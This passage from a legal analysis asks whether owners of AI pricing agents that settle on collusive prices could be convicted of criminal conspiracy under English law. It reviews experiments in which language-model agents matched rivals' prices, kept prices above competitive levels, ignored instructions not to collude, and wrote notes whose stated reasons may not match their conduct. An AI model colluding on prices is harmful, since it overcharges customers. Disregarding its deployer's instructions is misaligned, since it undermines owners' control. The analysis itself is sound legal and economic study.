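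Anthropic then removed all the direct channels. It reports that the agents still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Only this version resembles A and B, and the matching does not by itself show collusion. Sellers with identical costs would also match to the penny if they were competing fiercely, because each would charge little more than cost. Anthropic does not give the matched price or the agents' profits. Nor does it say whether a listing could contain anything besides a price. If sellers could write their own descriptions, they may still have had a way to send messages.

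### How two agents might both arrive at £20

If A's and B's agents both charge £20, they may have learned to reward each other for high prices and punish cuts. They may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Or they may be such similar models that they reached the same price independently. A price chart could look the same in each case, but who proposed what to whom would differ.

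Harrington defines collusion by a pattern of reward and punishment. Fish and her co-authors found signs of this pattern in GPT-4, whose prices tended to follow a rival's previous price up and down, and Garra found the same in DeepSeek. Suppose A's agent moves its price to £20, B's agent follows, and each has learned to answer a price cut with a deeper one. This is as close as agents that never communicate come to Posner's offer and acceptance, but no person at A or B made or accepted an offer.

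A pricing agent may appear to punish a rival without actually doing so. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), earlier researchers found that Q-learning algorithms punished price rises as well as price cuts, and did so even when prices were below the competitive level. An agent that reacts this way to any price change is hardly enforcing a bargain to keep prices high.

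A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) suggests that such a bargain, if there is one, would lie in what the particular agents had learned about each other. Pairs of agents running on the model GPT-6-Luna, with their own notes as memory, played five markets for 30 rounds and settled into collusive prices in three. The researchers saved those three markets and continued each for ten more rounds in several ways. Both prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 extra rounds with the original agents, in 9 of 30 when a fresh agent replaced one of them, and in 1 of 30 when fresh agents replaced both. Customers did not benefit from the replacements, because the fresh agents started by charging even more. When a salesman leaves a human cartel, his boss can tell his replacement what was agreed, but an agent's owner who never knew of any arrangement would have nothing to pass on.

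Agents can also set a high price by mistake. Suppose both agents happen to try £12 in one week and £20 in a later week. Customers split evenly each time, so A's agent records 50 sales a day at both prices and calculates that its price does not affect its sales. It therefore chooses £20, and B's agent does the same from its own figures. Neither has data showing that it could win all 100 customers by charging £19, and neither would punish the other for undercutting it.

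Researchers have found several versions of this mistake. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs which experiment once, estimate demand from the results and then pick the best price can keep prices high "without any punishment logic or learned threats". It also cites two studies of programs that keep experimenting, in which prices stayed high only if something linked the sellers, such as correlated experiments. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses algorithms that reach high prices even though they remember too little to threaten anyone. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two sellers that care only about current profit and cannot collude, yet from time to time both charge collusive prices before cutting them again. The paper concludes that an outsider cannot infer from such prices that a firm's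 algorithm has learned to collude.

Nobody has proposed anything in these cases, and two rivals do not make an agreement merely by each buying a poor pricing program. A's agent sets its price on a faulty inference from its own sales figures, and this can continue without B's consent. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an argument by Hartline that some high prices of this sort are better understood as a failure by each seller to compete than as collusion.

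Similarity between models could produce the same result. In every run of Lee's experiment, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Anthropic noticed the same tendency in other tasks, including a software project in which 18 out of 30 agents gave a new version of the code the same name. If A and B both bought Gemini, their agents might start at the same price because they were making the same calculation. Their purposes would then be parallel, not shared as the judges in *Johnson* required.

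But similarity can also make a cartel fail. When Anthropic had agents play repeated games in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all betrayed at the same moment and did badly. Four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets never moved from the opening price of 3.00, and the sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that agents from different companies colluded about as much as identical ones. So similar reasoning may explain an opening price or an identical figure, but it is a poor general explanation for high prices.

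Often nobody will know which explanation is right. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how the agents came to collude. They think this matters little to competition policy, because the price harms customers whatever produced it. But it matters a great deal in a criminal trial, because if a defence expert can show that a statistical mistake is a realistic explanation for £20, the jury cannot be sure that the agents were coordinating, let alone their owners.

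### Whether a change of price is a message

The best reply is that the agents communicated through their prices. The experiments give this some support. Keppo and colleagues found that prices rose much less when they hid one seller's past prices from the other. They also suggest that language models failed to coordinate with Q-learning algorithms because the algorithms could not interpret the cooperative pattern that the models were trying to establish. Bichler and colleagues describe an agent that occasionally returned to the highest price allowed, while its rival learned to charge a little less. The agent lost sales by doing this, but it kept the rival's price up. A prosecutor could call that an invitation and point to the words "other means of communication" in *Thomson*.

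However, a price earns the seller money whether or not a rival sees it. A nod across the street from A's owner serves only to communicate, whereas his agent's price of £20 also earns £10 on every sale. B's agent learns something from that price, but this does not make it a message to B, just as customers who buy less are not sending A a message. Gemini chose its opening price of 3.00 in every market, whoever its rivals were and before it knew anything about them, which suggests that the price was not the bold signal to rivals it resembles. After the first 30 rounds, Claude changed its price in only 3% of rounds and Gemini in only 8%, so the agents' prices did not amount to much of a conversation.

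The argument is stronger if a price change makes no sense except as a signal, as when an agent raises its price for two minutes in the middle of the night. An expert could test whether such changes are signals by hiding A's price from B's agent and checking whether A's agent still makes them after a while. If they stop, they were probably aimed at B's agent. Some price changes may therefore be messages, which could help a regulator who needs to prove contact between businesses. Those messages would not by themselves prove a conspiracy, because they pass between two pieces of software, and neither is a person who can agree under section 1.

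### What the agents write about their own prices

Language models leave evidence that older algorithms did not, because their output includes written reasons. One of the agents that Keppo and colleagues tested generated an explanation that it had priced slightly below its rival, "ensuring long-term sustainability by avoiding a potential price war". A prosecutor would put that statement before the jury if a pricing manager had written it in an email.

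The notes do have some effect on the prices, at least for GPT-4. Fish and her co-authors went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again. Prices came out significantly higher.

But the words that an agent uses are a poor guide to whether it is colluding. Across all the markets, Lee found "collude" or "collusion" in the notes of the Gemini and Claude agents in over 20% of rounds, and in DeepSeek's in 34%. In half of the all-DeepSeek markets, the sellers undercut each other a cent at a time until prices were near the competitive level, yet those agents still described the outcome as tacit collusion. The Gemini agents stuck at 3.00 called their position a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it was losing them money. GPT agents used these words in only 0.1% of rounds, but the all-GPT markets had the highest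 average price. A search of the records for incriminating words would therefore have missed the GPT markets while flagging DeepSeek markets where prices were close to competitive.

Lee treats the notes only as description, because a model's stated reasons need not be its real ones. Even honest reasons would not show whether the agents had agreed. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares agents' stated reasons with how they set prices, and argues that the two can match while the prices remain collusive. An agent may truthfully write that it is keeping its price at £20 because that has been profitable, but an agent with no understanding of its rival would write the same thing.

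The notes prove even less about the deployers. If A's agent writes "we have a stable understanding with B", that is not a confession by A's owner, who did not write it and may never have seen it. Once he reads it, it becomes evidence of what he knew from that date. What he then intended is a separate question. The note would be evidence of an agreement only if something connected it to B's owner, such as an email in which one owner sent the other an extract and suggested leaving the agents alone. Equally, harmless notes do not clear an owner who made a deal by telephone.

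### Evidence that could persuade a court

A court would need logs that record more than prices. Bichler and colleagues warn that an auditor who looks only at the instructions and the underlying model can miss what is keeping prices high, so the logs should also show what market history the agent received and how often it could change its price. The exact version of the model matters too. Lee ran the experiment on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a company had changed its model in between. With identical settings, average profit in the markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers was 5% of the way to the monopoly level on the first day and 65% on the second. An expert who reran A's agent once would therefore prove very little, whether or not they got £20 again. It would be better to restore the agent from a saved copy, with its notes intact, and repeat the test many times.

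The most obvious test is how the agent responds to a price cut, as Harrington proposed. But in Lee's settled markets, Gemini agents answered a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. An expert who fed one price cut to such an agent would probably see no reaction, even if the price was close to the monopoly level. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) makes a similar point about Q-learning algorithms, which can keep prices high permanently without punishing anybody, so tests for punishment miss them. The expert should also try a price increase, in case the agent reacts badly to any change. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a definition of non-collusion that would let regulators identify both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and those whose algorithms have learned collusive strategies. That would be useful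 to the CMA, but a criminal court would have to know which of the two it was dealing with, and even a clear case of learned punishment would still be evidence about software.

Instructions are more closely tied to the owners, because people usually write or at least approve them. An instruction to follow B's price increases and punish its cuts shows what A's owner wanted, but he could have wanted it without B's agreement. An instruction not to collude is some evidence in his favour even if the agent colluded anyway, since the experiments show that agents often disregard such instructions. His choice of software may also help him. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows mathematically that certain algorithms will not learn to collude, and an owner who deliberately bought one would be an unlikely conspirator. The most useful evidence for the prosecutor would be the same peculiar sentence in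 both shops' instructions. Jurors would want to know how it got there, and the defence would need an innocent explanation, such as a template from the supplier.

Knowledge of the rival's system could be the strongest evidence, if each owner acted on it. The German petrol stations gained from pricing software only when the local rival had it too, and in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues a patient agent kept its price higher against another patient agent than against one set to maximise profit only in the current round. Suppose A's owner finds out that B's agent is set to maximise profit over the next year, while his own is set to maximise profit this week, and he changes his to match. He may just have copied a successful competitor. But if B's owner told him the setting and asked him to match it so that both shops could stop cutting prices, the owners have agreed on something, and it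 doesn't matter that their agents never exchanged a message.

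## Whether knowing about collusion amounts to intending it

Even if a jury accepts that the owners of A and B agreed on something, the prosecutor must still prove what each owner meant to happen. In the United States, knowledge of the probable consequences is enough under *Gypsum*, and in Britain the CMA can fine a business that was only negligent. Section 1 of the 1977 Act requires more than either. The owners' state of mind also matters where the agreement is in doubt. A prosecutor with no emails or witnesses may argue that an owner who knew his agent was colluding, and let it continue, must have agreed to it.

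### What a conspirator must have in mind

A conspirator must intend to agree. If A's owner jerks his head to avoid a wasp, and B's owner takes it for a nod and raises his price, there is no agreement, because only B's owner thinks they have made one. A conspirator must also intend that at least one of the parties will commit the object offence.

A person can commit some crimes without knowing every fact that makes the conduct criminal. For a conspiracy to commit such a crime, section 1(2) of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* is stricter, and the defendant "and at least one other party" must both "intend or know" that those facts will exist when the conduct takes place. If there are only two parties and one lacks that intention or knowledge, neither is guilty of conspiracy.

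A person can commit fraud by making a statement that he knows *might* be untrue. Suppose that, in the hospital tender, A's owner and his sales manager suspect, but do not know, that their agent looks at B's past bids. They still decide to sign the declaration that they priced "without regard to any competitor's prices", and it turns out to be false. Whoever signed it dishonestly may be guilty of fraud. But the two of them are probably not guilty of conspiracy to commit fraud, because neither knew that the statement would be false or intended it to be.

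Knowing about collusion is not enough to make someone a conspirator under section 1(2). The Law Commission separates what an offender does, what results from it, and the surrounding circumstances that make it criminal, such as the fact that goods are stolen. A conspirator must intend the conduct and any result that the offence requires, and knowledge is enough only for the circumstances. The conduct in the cartel offence is agreeing, so an owner who knows that two programs are holding a price at £20 does not yet know of anything that the offence forbids.

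### Whether a conspirator must intend the crime to happen

In *Regina v Anderson* (1986), the House of Lords came close to removing the need to intend the crime. Anderson had agreed to supply wire cutters for a prison escape, but later said he had never meant the plan to go ahead and had not believed it could succeed. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases*, a collection of case summaries for students, the Lords held that this was no defence. It was enough that Anderson knew the agreed conduct would be a crime and intended to play some part in it.

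Both parts of that ruling caused problems. The Law Commission pointed out that if conspirators need not intend the crime, two people who agree to steal could be guilty even though each secretly planned to abscond and neither intended a theft to happen. A gang leader who recruits others and then stays at home might escape conviction if every conspirator must intend to play a part.

In *Siracusa* (1990), the Court of Appeal dealt with the gang leader by holding that the sentence in *Anderson* about playing a part was not binding and that participation can be passive. The Privy Council, which sits in London and hears appeals from some other jurisdictions, considered the need for intention in a Hong Kong case. ICLR's *Yip Chiu-Cheung v The Queen*, an entry in an index of law reports, records that an undercover agent agreed with Yip to export drugs and meant to carry out the agreement for a justifiable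 motive. Yip argued that he could not have conspired with an officer who had no criminal intent. The Privy Council upheld Yip's conviction because the agent intended to export the drugs, and a good motive does not cancel that intention. An officer who only pretended to join, and meant to make arrests before any drugs were exported, would not have been a conspirator.

The House of Lords never overruled *Anderson*, and English courts are not normally bound by the Privy Council. The Law Commission thinks the confusion may have begun when Parliament dropped a clause from the 1977 Bill that expressly required intention. In practice, though, trial judges now ask juries about intention. In *Rush and Leighton*, the judge asked the jury whether each defendant intended the VAT to go unpaid, and the Court of Appeal approved those directions in 2026. Prosecutors should therefore expect to have to prove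 a deployer's intention.

Under *Yip*, an owner who agreed on £20 with B would still have intended to fix the price, even if his only motive was to save his staff from a price war. An owner who planned to cheat from the start has a better argument. Suppose A's owner promises to charge £20 but already plans to charge £19 the next day and take £900. He intends to hold up B's price but not his own, whereas the cartel offence requires a reciprocal arrangement. If the jury believes him, B's owner has no fellow conspirator either. Few juries would believe him without evidence such as a £19 price loaded into the software before he made the promise.

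Somebody in Anderson's position might now be guilty of a different crime, that of encouraging or assisting an offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007. The Law Commission thinks one of the Act's offences might cover some variations on his facts. That offence could also apply to a supplier who sells pricing software to two owners, believing they are about to make a price-fixing deal and that the software will help them, but not caring whether the deal lasts.

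### From purpose to suspicion

The clearest form of intention is purpose, where a person wants something to happen and acts to bring it about. Under *Woollin* (1998), a jury may also find that a defendant intended a result he did not want if it was virtually certain to follow from his actions and he realised that it was. In that case, a father killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface, but the prosecution did not say he had wanted to kill him. It is not enough that the result was likely. The Law Commission applies the same test to conspiracy.

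A person can know something only if it is true. In *Regina v Montila and Others* (2004), a money-laundering case, the House of Lords said, "A person cannot know that something is A when in fact it is B." This could matter a good deal with pricing agents. If the agents reached £20 because each had misread its own sales figures, agent A's owner cannot have known that they were colluding, however sure he was.

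*Saik*, in which a money changer admitted only suspicion, shows that suspicion falls well short of knowledge. The Law Commission recounts that his bureau de change had been turning over £1,000 a week before he began exchanging millions. Surveillance officers repeatedly saw him meet another alleged conspirator in a car near his office, with sacks of sterling. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, explains that conspirators agree about the future, when the relevant fact may not yet exist. The parties had not identified the money when they agreed, so the prosecution had to prove that Saik *intended* it to be the proceeds of crime. If they had identified it by then, he would have had to know where it came from.

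The judges in *Saik* disagreed about what counts as knowing. Lord Nicholls thought that a conspirator needs first-hand knowledge, so someone who relies on what a fellow conspirator tells him has only a belief. Lord Brown thought that belief could sometimes be enough. Lord Hope treated wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning the truth, as equivalent to knowledge, but the Law Commission disagrees with him. The owner of a pricing agent usually learns what it is doing from a report or an expert, so on Lord Nicholls's approach he might never count as knowing it.

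The Court of Appeal held in *Suchedina v Regina* (2006) that it is not enough that a defendant "is prepared to take the risk" that the money is criminal, so recklessness does not suffice.

| State of mind | Meaning | Enough for intending the crime? | Enough for a fact under section 1(2)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Acting in order to bring something about | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual certainty | Realising that something is bound to follow, wanted or not | Yes, if the jury infers intention from it | Probably, as a form of intention |
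| Knowledge | Being aware of something true | No, though it may be evidence | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | Avoiding the truth so as not to know it | No | Disputed |
| Suspicion | Thinking that something may be true | No | No |
| Recklessness | Seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it | No | No |

A person can also intend something conditionally. In *Jackson* (1985), three men agreed that a friend on trial for burglary should be shot in the leg if the jury convicted him, so that he would get a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiracy even though he might have been acquitted. Two owners who agree to reset their agents to £20 if a price war breaks out likewise intend to do so, even if it never does.

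### The reform that Parliament did not make

The Law Commission accepted that *Saik* had applied the 1977 Act correctly. In 2009 it recommended making recklessness about a circumstance enough for conspiracy if the object offence required only negligence about it, or no fault at all. If the object offence required suspicion, belief or knowledge, a conspirator would have needed the same state of mind.

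One of the Law Commission's arguments was that a court applying the existing law could acquit the central figures and convict their helper. Two men who agree to have sex with a woman, realising that she may not consent, are not guilty of conspiracy to rape under *Saik*. A third man who offers them condoms, knowing what they plan, can be guilty of assisting rape, because recklessness about consent is enough for that offence. The Crown Prosecution Service, the senior judiciary and police bodies supported the Commission. Its opponents included the Criminal Bar Association and Ivan Krolick QC, who had represented Saik. They argued that the law should require a strict mental element because people can commit conspiracy long before anyone does any harm.

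The reform never became law, and the official text of section 1, in a version checked to February 2025, contains no reference to recklessness.

The change would have made little difference to A and B even if Parliament had enacted it, because it concerned only circumstances. In the same report, the Law Commission insisted on intention as to conduct and results. It gave the example of two robbers who plan to use serious violence on an elderly man if he resists, and realise that he might die of shock. They have conspired to rob him and to cause him serious harm, but not to murder him. An owner who realises that his agent might end up colluding is in a similar position, except that the robbers have at least agreed on something criminal.

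### Three owners who switch on an agent

The owner who never thought about collusion is the easiest to acquit. He wanted a program that made money, and it did not occur to him that two such programs might stop competing, though perhaps it should have. The Law Commission considered a case in which two wine merchants take a telephone order from a friend's 17-year-old son, mistaking his voice for his father's. It thought the merchants should not be guilty of conspiracy even if they ought to have realised who was calling. The criminal law scholar Antony Duff and a body representing circuit judges would have applied the object offence's own test, which in that case would include having reasonable cause to believe that the boy was under 18. But they too were discussing people who had agreed to do something.

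A second owner has been told by his supplier, or has read in one of the experiments, that agents of this kind sometimes settle on high prices. He switches the agent on anyway. If the risk was unreasonable, he was reckless, but recklessness is not enough for the offence. A stronger warning would not necessarily change the result. If the supplier told him that the price was virtually certain to rise to £20, a jury could find under *Woollin* that he intended the high price. But the object offence is the cartel offence, and to intend that, he would have to intend that somebody agree to fix prices. Nobody has warned him of any such agreement.

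The warning could still damage his defence later. If B's owner sends him a vague message, such as "Good to see we're both being sensible", he cannot easily claim he had no idea what it was about.

An owner might compare two pricing agents, see that one starts price wars and the other avoids them, and buy the second because it tends to produce high prices. High prices are then his purpose, which is the strongest form of intention. Morally he looks worse than Saik, who only suspected. Yet his position is almost the reverse of Anderson's, because Anderson said he had agreed to a crime without intending it, while this owner intends the outcome of a cartel without having agreed to one. A shopkeeper has the same purpose if he opens in a town with one complacent competitor in the hope that neither will have to cut prices, and he commits no crime by doing so.

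Adding a second person at shop A does not help the prosecutor much. Suppose the owner and his pricing manager discuss the two products and choose the one that avoids price wars. The two have plainly agreed on something, and both intend high prices. But they have agreed to buy software and let it run. Unless their plan includes reaching an arrangement with someone at B, carrying it out will not involve committing the cartel offence, so it is not a criminal conspiracy.

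His purpose would matter if the prosecutor found some contact with B. An email in which he wrote "this is the one that won't undercut" could help a jury decide what a nod meant, or why he passed his settings to B's owner. Without such contact, the email would prove only what he hoped for.

### The owner who finds out and does nothing

The hardest case is the owner who switches his agent on innocently, learns from the records two months later that A and B have stopped competing, and leaves it running. He then knows that the high price is very likely to continue, and he could end it the same day by telling the agent to undercut B. A jury could easily find that he wants the price to stay high.

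The prosecutor's best authority is *Siracusa*. In the passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Rush and Leighton*, the judges said that consent, meaning "the agreement or adherence to the agreement", can be inferred if the defendant "knew what was going on". They added that "his failure to stop the unlawful activity" also establishes his intention to further the crime. On a quick reading, this describes A's owner, who knew about the collusion and did not stop it.

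But a person can adhere only to an agreement that exists. The judges in *Siracusa* gave the example of a company director who lets a fellow director use the company for smuggling drugs. The smuggling is already criminal before the first director decides what to do about it, and his silence allows it to continue under the company's name. In Leighton's case, too, there was already a conspiracy to join, and he had attended a meeting where its members discussed it. A witness said that Leighton wanted nothing more to do with the metal trade after that meeting, but the jury evidently did not believe this.

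When A's owner reads his records, he finds two programs responding to each other's prices. Nobody at A has agreed anything with anybody at B, so there is no agreement for his silence to endorse. There is also no "unlawful activity" for him to stop, because it is not unlawful for shops to charge the same price. *Siracusa* deals with a defendant who denies being part of a conspiracy, but A's owner denies that there was one.

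If B's owner has also read his records and done nothing, the two owners' silence does not make an agreement, because neither has consented to anything that came from the other. The Law Commission observes that an agreement to do something normally implies an intention that it be done. Intention implies agreement less reliably, since people intend many things they have never agreed on with anyone.

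*Siracusa* would become useful if somebody at A had made a deal. Suppose A's head of pricing has emailed his counterpart at B and they have agreed to leave both agents alone. A's managing director finds the emails, understands them, and says nothing while the profits come in. A jury could infer that he has joined the agreement, because he has the power to end his company's part in it. It would have less reason to infer this about a junior analyst who saw the same emails, because he had no power to stop the agreement and his failure to do so is weak evidence of what he wanted.

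The timing of the owner's discovery is also a problem. In *Thomson*, the judge said that the prosecution must prove each conspirator's intention "at the time when the agreement was made". An owner who learns of the collusion in March cannot have formed a guilty intention in January. The prosecutor would therefore have to say that he entered or joined an agreement in March, even though all he did on the day he found out was close a spreadsheet.

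If he tells his staff never to send him the pricing reports because he would rather not know, a court that followed Lord Hope might treat him as knowing what they contain. But wilful blindness can at most stand in for knowledge of a fact, so it cannot establish that he made an agreement with his rival.

### When each owner knows that the other knows

The case against the owners is stronger if both have discovered the pattern, and stronger still if each knows that the other has. If only A's owner understands the pattern, he has to fear that B's owner will discover it and tell his agent to undercut. If he knows that B's owner also understands it and is leaving his agent alone, he can expect the price to hold. Each owner's decision not to cut his price then depends partly on what he thinks the other has decided.

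Two employees who share an office each notice that the other comes in late, and each knows that the other has noticed. Neither tells the boss, because the other could report him too. Many people would say that they have an understanding, although they have never discussed it. The owners of A and B are in much the same position, and a jury might think that they have an understanding too.

This kind of mutual knowledge comes close to proving intention, because both owners want the high price to continue and know that it depends on both of them. Whether it also proves agreement depends heavily on how each learned about the other. They might have learned from a third party, such as a trade magazine reporting that both shops used learning agents and that both owners had declined to change them. But if B's owner had told A's owner himself, he might have been making an offer, as in the exchange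 of emails about leaving the agents alone.

Another test is whether either owner could complain if the other changed his mind. In the poster cartel, the man at Trod threatened to retaliate when GB eye's prices slipped, because GB eye had promised not to undercut. If B's owner switched his agent to aggressive pricing tomorrow, A's owner would be disappointed, but he could not say that B's owner had broken his word. The case of the late employees is less clear, since one who reported the other might well be accused of betrayal. No case discussed here decides whether such an understanding, reached without contact, is enough under section 1. The rule in *Mehta*, that separate designs do not become a conspiracy by being similar, suggests that it is not. A court that disagreed would have to explain how either owner let the other know that he accepted.

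The case would change if one of the owners gave up profit by acting on the understanding. Suppose A's supplier releases an update that would make A's agent cut its price to £15 and earn more for the first few weeks. A's owner refuses the update and writes in an internal note, "B has turned it down too, and he's relying on us." The note is evidence of his purpose and of his belief that B's owner is counting on him. The prosecutor would ask where that belief came from. If A's owner could not say, a jury might conclude that the two owners had been in touch.

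### Looking for the programmer's state of mind

If the owner's state of mind is hard to connect with the price, a court might look at the programmer's instead. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine disrupted the market, and B2C2's program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 250 times its usual price in bitcoin. Boonen had given the program a very high fallback price for when it could not find enough orders to work from.

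Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the sales should be undone because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the sales took place, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the sales. The majority held that he had not set the fallback price believing it would catch buyers who were making a mistake. Lord Mance dissented and would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades, because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

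The majority's approach made sense because the program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output. Any human thought behind the sales had gone into the program beforehand. The same approach would suit what Ezrachi and Stucke call a predictable agent. If a programmer at shop A writes a rule that follows B's price increases and punishes B's cuts, it makes sense to ask what he expected the rule to achieve, and his answer is evidence of A's purpose. That answer is not evidence of an agreement with B unless he expected B's cooperation because someone at B had offered it.

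A learning agent has no such rule when its owner switches it on, so a court that examined the programmer's mind on that day might find only a wish to make the software profitable. The period that the Singapore court chose helps somewhat, because it runs until the sale and so could include what people learned while the agent was running. But that again raises the question of what an owner who has read the records agreed to.

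With a language model, it is also unclear who the programmer is. Boonen was a director of the company that made the trades, but the engineers who trained the model that A uses probably work for an AI company and have never heard of A or B. The owner's written instructions are better evidence of his state of mind, since they are the part of the system that he controls and understands. But he may have copied them from the supplier, or another model may have rewritten them, as in Tian's experiment.

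*Quoine* also decided a different question, whether a sale should stand, and as a Singapore decision it does not bind an English court. The judges could hold B2C2's customers to a bargain that nobody at B2C2 had thought about when its program made it, but a criminal court cannot convict A's owner of conspiracy on that basis. If he first learned of the £20 price when the police showed him the chart, he could not have intended it before then.
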